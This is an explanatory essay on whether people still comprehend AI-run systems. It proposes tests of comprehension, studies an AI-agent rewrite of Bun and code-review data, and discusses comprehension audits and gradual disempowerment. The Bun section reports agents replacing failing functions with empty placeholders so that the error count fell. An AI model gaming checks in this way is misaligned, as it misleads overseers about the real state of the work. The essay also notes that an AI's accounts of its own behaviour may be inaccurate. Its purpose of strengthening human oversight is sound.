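The trial doesn't isolate the method completely. GPT Tutor also had better information about the problems, so its users received fewer wrong answers as well as more hints. Either difference could have helped them in the exam. The tutor avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students with a textbook. Their practice scores were more than twice as high, so a teacher who saw only those scores would have thought they were learning much faster.

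### Performance with the tool and understanding without it

In the GPT Base results, performance with the tool and understanding without it moved in opposite directions. In the Go study, unaided play improved as the machines did. One likely reason for the difference is that Go professionals study with a program but have to compete without it, so its advice helps them only if they absorb it. The students and programmers could finish their tasks without absorbing anything. However, none of these studies varied whether people expected to work alone later, and professional Go players differ from high school students in many other ways.

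A decline in unaided skill isn't always a problem. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division, and Engelbart cared about the performance of the whole system. A tool that makes someone 48% better with it and 17% worse without it, as with GPT Base, improves their average performance if they have it for more than 26% of their work (17/65). If the tool is almost always available, the loss seems hardly worth worrying about.

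But this calculation counts only the work people do with the tool or without it, and leaves out checking what the tool produces. A student who could solve the problems alone might have noticed that about half of GPT Base's answers were wrong, but one who depended on the tool couldn't tell, even while using it.

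## Using the model to judge whether people comprehend an AI-run system

Engelbart's model can help to judge whether people still comprehend an AI-run system, an activity in which AI carries out most of the steps and at least some of the planning and supervision. Good results can't settle the question, because someone can follow correct advice without understanding it. Engelbart never turned the model into a test. The following procedure uses his terms, but it is a new construction that nobody has tried out:

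1. Name the activity and the people who answer for it.
2. List the main steps, and mark each as explicit-human, explicit-artifact or composite.
3. Find out who does the executive work in each step, and who can overrule whom.
4. Write down what people need to understand to make the decisions that are still theirs.
5. Find the views that give them this understanding, and compare a sample of those views with the system itself.
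6. Compare how often the AI changes with how often people update their terms, methods and training.
7. Test what the people understand.

Suppose an AI system orders the stock for a grocery store. What the manager needs to understand can be sorted under four headings that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* takes from research on teams: the task (what the store should have on its shelves), the equipment (how the system forecasts sales and where it goes wrong), the team (what the manager and the system are each good at) and the interaction (who does what, and when the manager should step in). If the system's supplier updates it every month but trained the manager only in January, the manager's training is five updates out of date by June.

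Four tests can show whether the manager's understanding is good enough:

| Test | A task for the manager | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the system will do | Say how the order will change if a holiday weekend is unusually hot | Assume it will do what it did last time |
| Explain a failure | Work out why it ordered no milk | Repeat the system's own explanation |
| Change it safely | Limit the fish order without disturbing anything else | Make the change and be lucky |
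| Take over a part | Order the bread by hand for a day | Copy yesterday's order |

The last column shows why the tests need care. A manager who always predicts the usual order will be right most days, so the questions should be about unusual days. There should also be several questions, to make passing by luck unlikely. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. The manager should explain the failure before reading the AI system's account of its own behavior, because that account may be inaccurate.

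*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes the closest published procedure. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the process they followed, but would not have to explain the root causes of an AI model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Asking people to change the system or take over part of it, as well as answer questions, takes longer but makes it harder to pass just by talking well.

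### Eleven days of Bun

The recent rewrite of Bun, a program that developers use to run, test and package JavaScript code, shows what the procedure can reveal. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, not counting comments. In May 2026, AI agents translated them into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude worked at once, with one engineer supervising, and that he merged the result into the main version of Bun after 11 days.

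Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good. Willison (2026), a software developer, found independent evidence that the new version is in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and his copy contained the names of 563 Rust files.

The main steps divide as follows:

| Step | Who did it | Kind of process |
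|---|---|---|
| Writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust | Sumner and Claude, after talking for about three hours | Composite |
| Translating 1,448 files | Agents | Explicit-artifact |
| Reviewing each change | At least two other agents | Explicit-artifact |
| Fixing about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failed tests | Agents | Explicit-artifact |
| Watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions | Sumner, with Claude | Composite |
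| Deciding to merge | Sumner, after checking the test results | Composite |

Sumner kept the most general executive work. He set the goal, chose to translate everything at once, and decided that the Rust should follow the Zig closely. The agents decided how to fix each error, and the lists of errors and failed tests largely determined what they worked on next. When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. At one point, when he wanted the code to compile, the agents began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Someone who watched only the number of errors would have thought the work was going well. Sumner noticed the placeholders and changed the instructions, and a few hours later the agents had stopped adding them.

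Sumner could not have read everything. The agents translated about 48,700 lines of Zig a day. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading the Zig once would take about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. Careful review is probably slower. In a 2009 study of programmers checking their own work, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk found that 200 lines an hour or fewer was an effective rate. At 200 lines an hour, the reading would take twice as long. Anyone checking the translation would also have to read the Rust. Sumner writes that he read a lot of the code in both languages side by side, but he doesn't say how much.

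The best reply is that he didn't need to read it all. He had written the first version of Bun himself, and he argues that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands a literal translation of it. In Engelbart's terms, he already had most of the mental structure he needed, and he chose a literal translation, which kept that structure useful. A new design would have made much of it obsolete.

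That understanding was least reliable where the two languages look alike but behave differently. Sumner counts 19 known regressions (faults the old version didn't have), all since fixed, and says most came from such code. In one case, a single line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig runs a line like this in every version of the program, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive. The file therefore never reached the list, and for some projects web pages stopped updating properly while developers edited them.

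Bun's tests had missed these faults. On one operating system, the suite contains 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. They can replace a great deal of reading, but only for behavior that somebody thought to check. Another regression occurred because an agent used a temporary value of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. A comment in the code described the number as a stand-in, so someone reading that file could have asked about it. Someone who saw only that every test had passed would not have known about it.

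Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, makes a broader objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why anyone should trust the tests to check a million new lines, which he considers unreviewed, when they missed many bugs in the old code. Kelley is an interested party too, since Bun was one of Zig's best-known users. Testing the rewrite was also easier than he suggests, because the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, bugs included. But his objection holds for anything the tests don't cover, and they can't show whether anyone understands the code.

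The change of language did give the team a useful new way to search the code. Rust programmers must use the word "unsafe" to mark code whose memory safety the compiler can't guarantee, and anyone can search for that word. Sumner reports about 27,000 such lines out of 780,000. At 400 lines an hour, somebody could read them in about 68 hours, compared with 1,950 hours for all the code. The search would not have found the missing file or the temporary value, though, because neither was a memory safety problem.

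Sumner's methods kept up with the agents fairly well. He revised their instructions within hours, and his team later added a program that feeds random input to parts of Bun around the clock. The program has led to about 15 proposed fixes, few enough for people to review.

Sumner's account gives only partial evidence on the four tests. He explains several regressions precisely, but only after they had happened and perhaps with Claude's help. The team has fixed the regressions and kept changing the code, but with AI. Sumner doesn't describe anyone predicting how the new code would behave or working on it without AI. He could probably take over parts of it because of his history with Bun, which a programmer joining the team now won't have. His account is therefore good evidence that he understood what Bun should do and how to direct the agents, but weak evidence that anyone understood the new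 code in detail.

### Twice as many changes

Most programmers who supervise AI didn't create the software they work on. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

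| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The increase of 2.09 times in the first row is based on the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. He and his colleagues estimate that AI accounts for a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, and warn that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

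For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were not doing less detailed reviewing overall. But the number that no human had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were merged fell only slightly, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

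Steady rates are even weaker evidence of understanding. A reviewer who doesn't understand a change may approve it just as readily as one who does, and a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and traces it to the change. Suppose five of every 100 changes are faulty and people notice and revert four of them, for a revert rate of 4%. If the number of changes doubles to 200, 20 are faulty and people notice and revert only eight, the rate is still 4%, although changes are twice as likely to be faulty and the share of faults that people notice has halved. Sound code that nobody understands wouldn't affect the revert rate at all, and the problem would appear later, when someone had to change the code.

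The evidence on how closely people look at AI-written code is mixed. At this company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and spent about 20% longer in human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. When people took part, they were often instructing the agent rather than assessing the code independently.

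None of these studies measures understanding. An approval without a comment may mean that the reviewer read every line and had nothing to add, or that they didn't read any. To find out, researchers could pick recently approved changes at random and ask the reviewers what each change would do with an unusual input.

### Objections to the model as a standard

The procedure produces a list of what people could and couldn't do, but no score or pass mark. Engelbart's definition makes this worse by requiring only the comprehension that suits a person's "particular needs". A company could decide that its reviewers need to know only whether the tests passed, and then conclude that they all understand enough.

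The company could avoid this by having an outsider set the standard in advance. Under the rules Bodkin and colleagues propose, someone on the team must be able to answer any question about the design, code and process of each important part. One critical gap is enough to fail, and the company must then pause any release that depends on the work. The auditors still have to judge what is critical, but the company can't lower the standard after seeing the answers.

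Random audits can also help estimate how much of the work staff can't explain. If they can't explain a quarter of it, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, because 1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99. If they can't explain 5% of it, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Passing all 17 audits doesn't show that failures are rare, because there is still about a 5% chance of that result when 16% of the work would fail.

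Engelbart's model also takes one person as its unit, but teams run most large systems. Bodkin and colleagues accept that no individual can answer for everything and ask only that somebody can answer for each part. But in a store, one person could understand pricing and another ordering, while nobody realizes that a price cut will empty the shelves. A team therefore needs someone who understands the connections between parts, and its tests should include failures that involve several parts. It must also plan for people leaving. Under the proposed audits, the remaining staff of an important system would have about two months to re-establish the lost understanding if they want to keep building on the work.

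The objection that the model assumes humans set the goals is harder to answer. An agent may pursue a different goal from the one its user intended, as when Claude filled Bun with placeholders. A person may also adopt a goal because an AI system suggested it. Asking who does the executive work can reveal either problem, but the model doesn't show what the person should do about it. It measures comprehension against the person's purposes, so it gives little guidance when those purposes came from an AI system.

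Finally, people may stop checking because they gain nothing from it. The company that He and colleagues studied had a target for merged pull requests, and a reviewer who spent an hour understanding one slowed the company's progress toward that target. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also note that Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. The human can do all of this without understanding the results.

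The model doesn't explain why anyone would make the effort, just as it didn't explain why office workers would learn NLS. Audits might provide a reason. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues would protect individuals from punishment for a failed audit, so the pressure would come mainly from pausing the release. That would give managers a reason to allow time for checking, but also to resist the audits.

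### Situation awareness

Situation awareness, an older idea from research on pilots and other operators, is easier to measure. In 1995 the American engineer Mica Endsley described it at three levels. A person perceives what is around them, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next. A pilot might see that the fuel gauge reads low, realize that the plane is using more fuel than planned, and foresee that it won't reach its destination.

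Endsley measures awareness by stopping a simulation at random moments, hiding the displays, asking the operator questions and comparing the answers with the actual state of the simulation. This gives a percentage of correct answers for each level of awareness. She and Esin Kiris used such questions in an experiment on automated navigation. People who had been less aware of the situation made decisions more slowly after the automation failed, and people stayed more aware when the system left them more control.

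A company could do the same with people who supervise AI agents by pausing the work, hiding the screens and asking what the agents are doing, why, and what they will do next. Scoring the answers would give the procedure the numbers it lacks. But the method works best when somebody knows the right answers, and there may be nobody who knows why an agent did what it did.

Situation awareness also concerns the present state of a system more than how it is built. During the Bun port, someone could have known which tests were failing and which would probably pass by evening without understanding any Rust. An expert returning from vacation would understand the code but not know what had happened that week. Endsley recognized that long-term knowledge supports situation awareness, so her measure complements the four tests. Her measure suits a supervisor who may have to step in within minutes, while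 the ability to change the system safely matters more to someone who will maintain it for years.

### Understanding without influence

Both approaches assume that people who understand a system can do something about it. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt this. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less need to respond to what people want. People might try to use the law to protect their place in the economy, but wealth earned by AI could influence the law too. Humanity could lose most of its influence this way without any AI system seizing power or anyone being deceived.

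In a town where AI does nearly all the work and the companies that own it pay nearly all the taxes, the residents might be able to predict every budget decision and explain it correctly. They would pass two of the four tests, but the council would have little reason to listen if they objected.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, and their argument depends on how much of people's influence comes from being needed. The residents would still have votes, which they could use to tax the companies or replace the council, and they would vote better if they understood the budget. So comprehension may help people keep their influence, even if it can't guarantee it.

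The difference between understanding a change and being able to stop it already matters on a small scale. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A programmer could understand such a change and see that it was a mistake, but it might be merged into the code before they could object. Tests of understanding alone would miss this, so the procedure also includes finding out who can overrule whom. For each important decision, that means naming a person who can say no and checking whether the system stops when they do.
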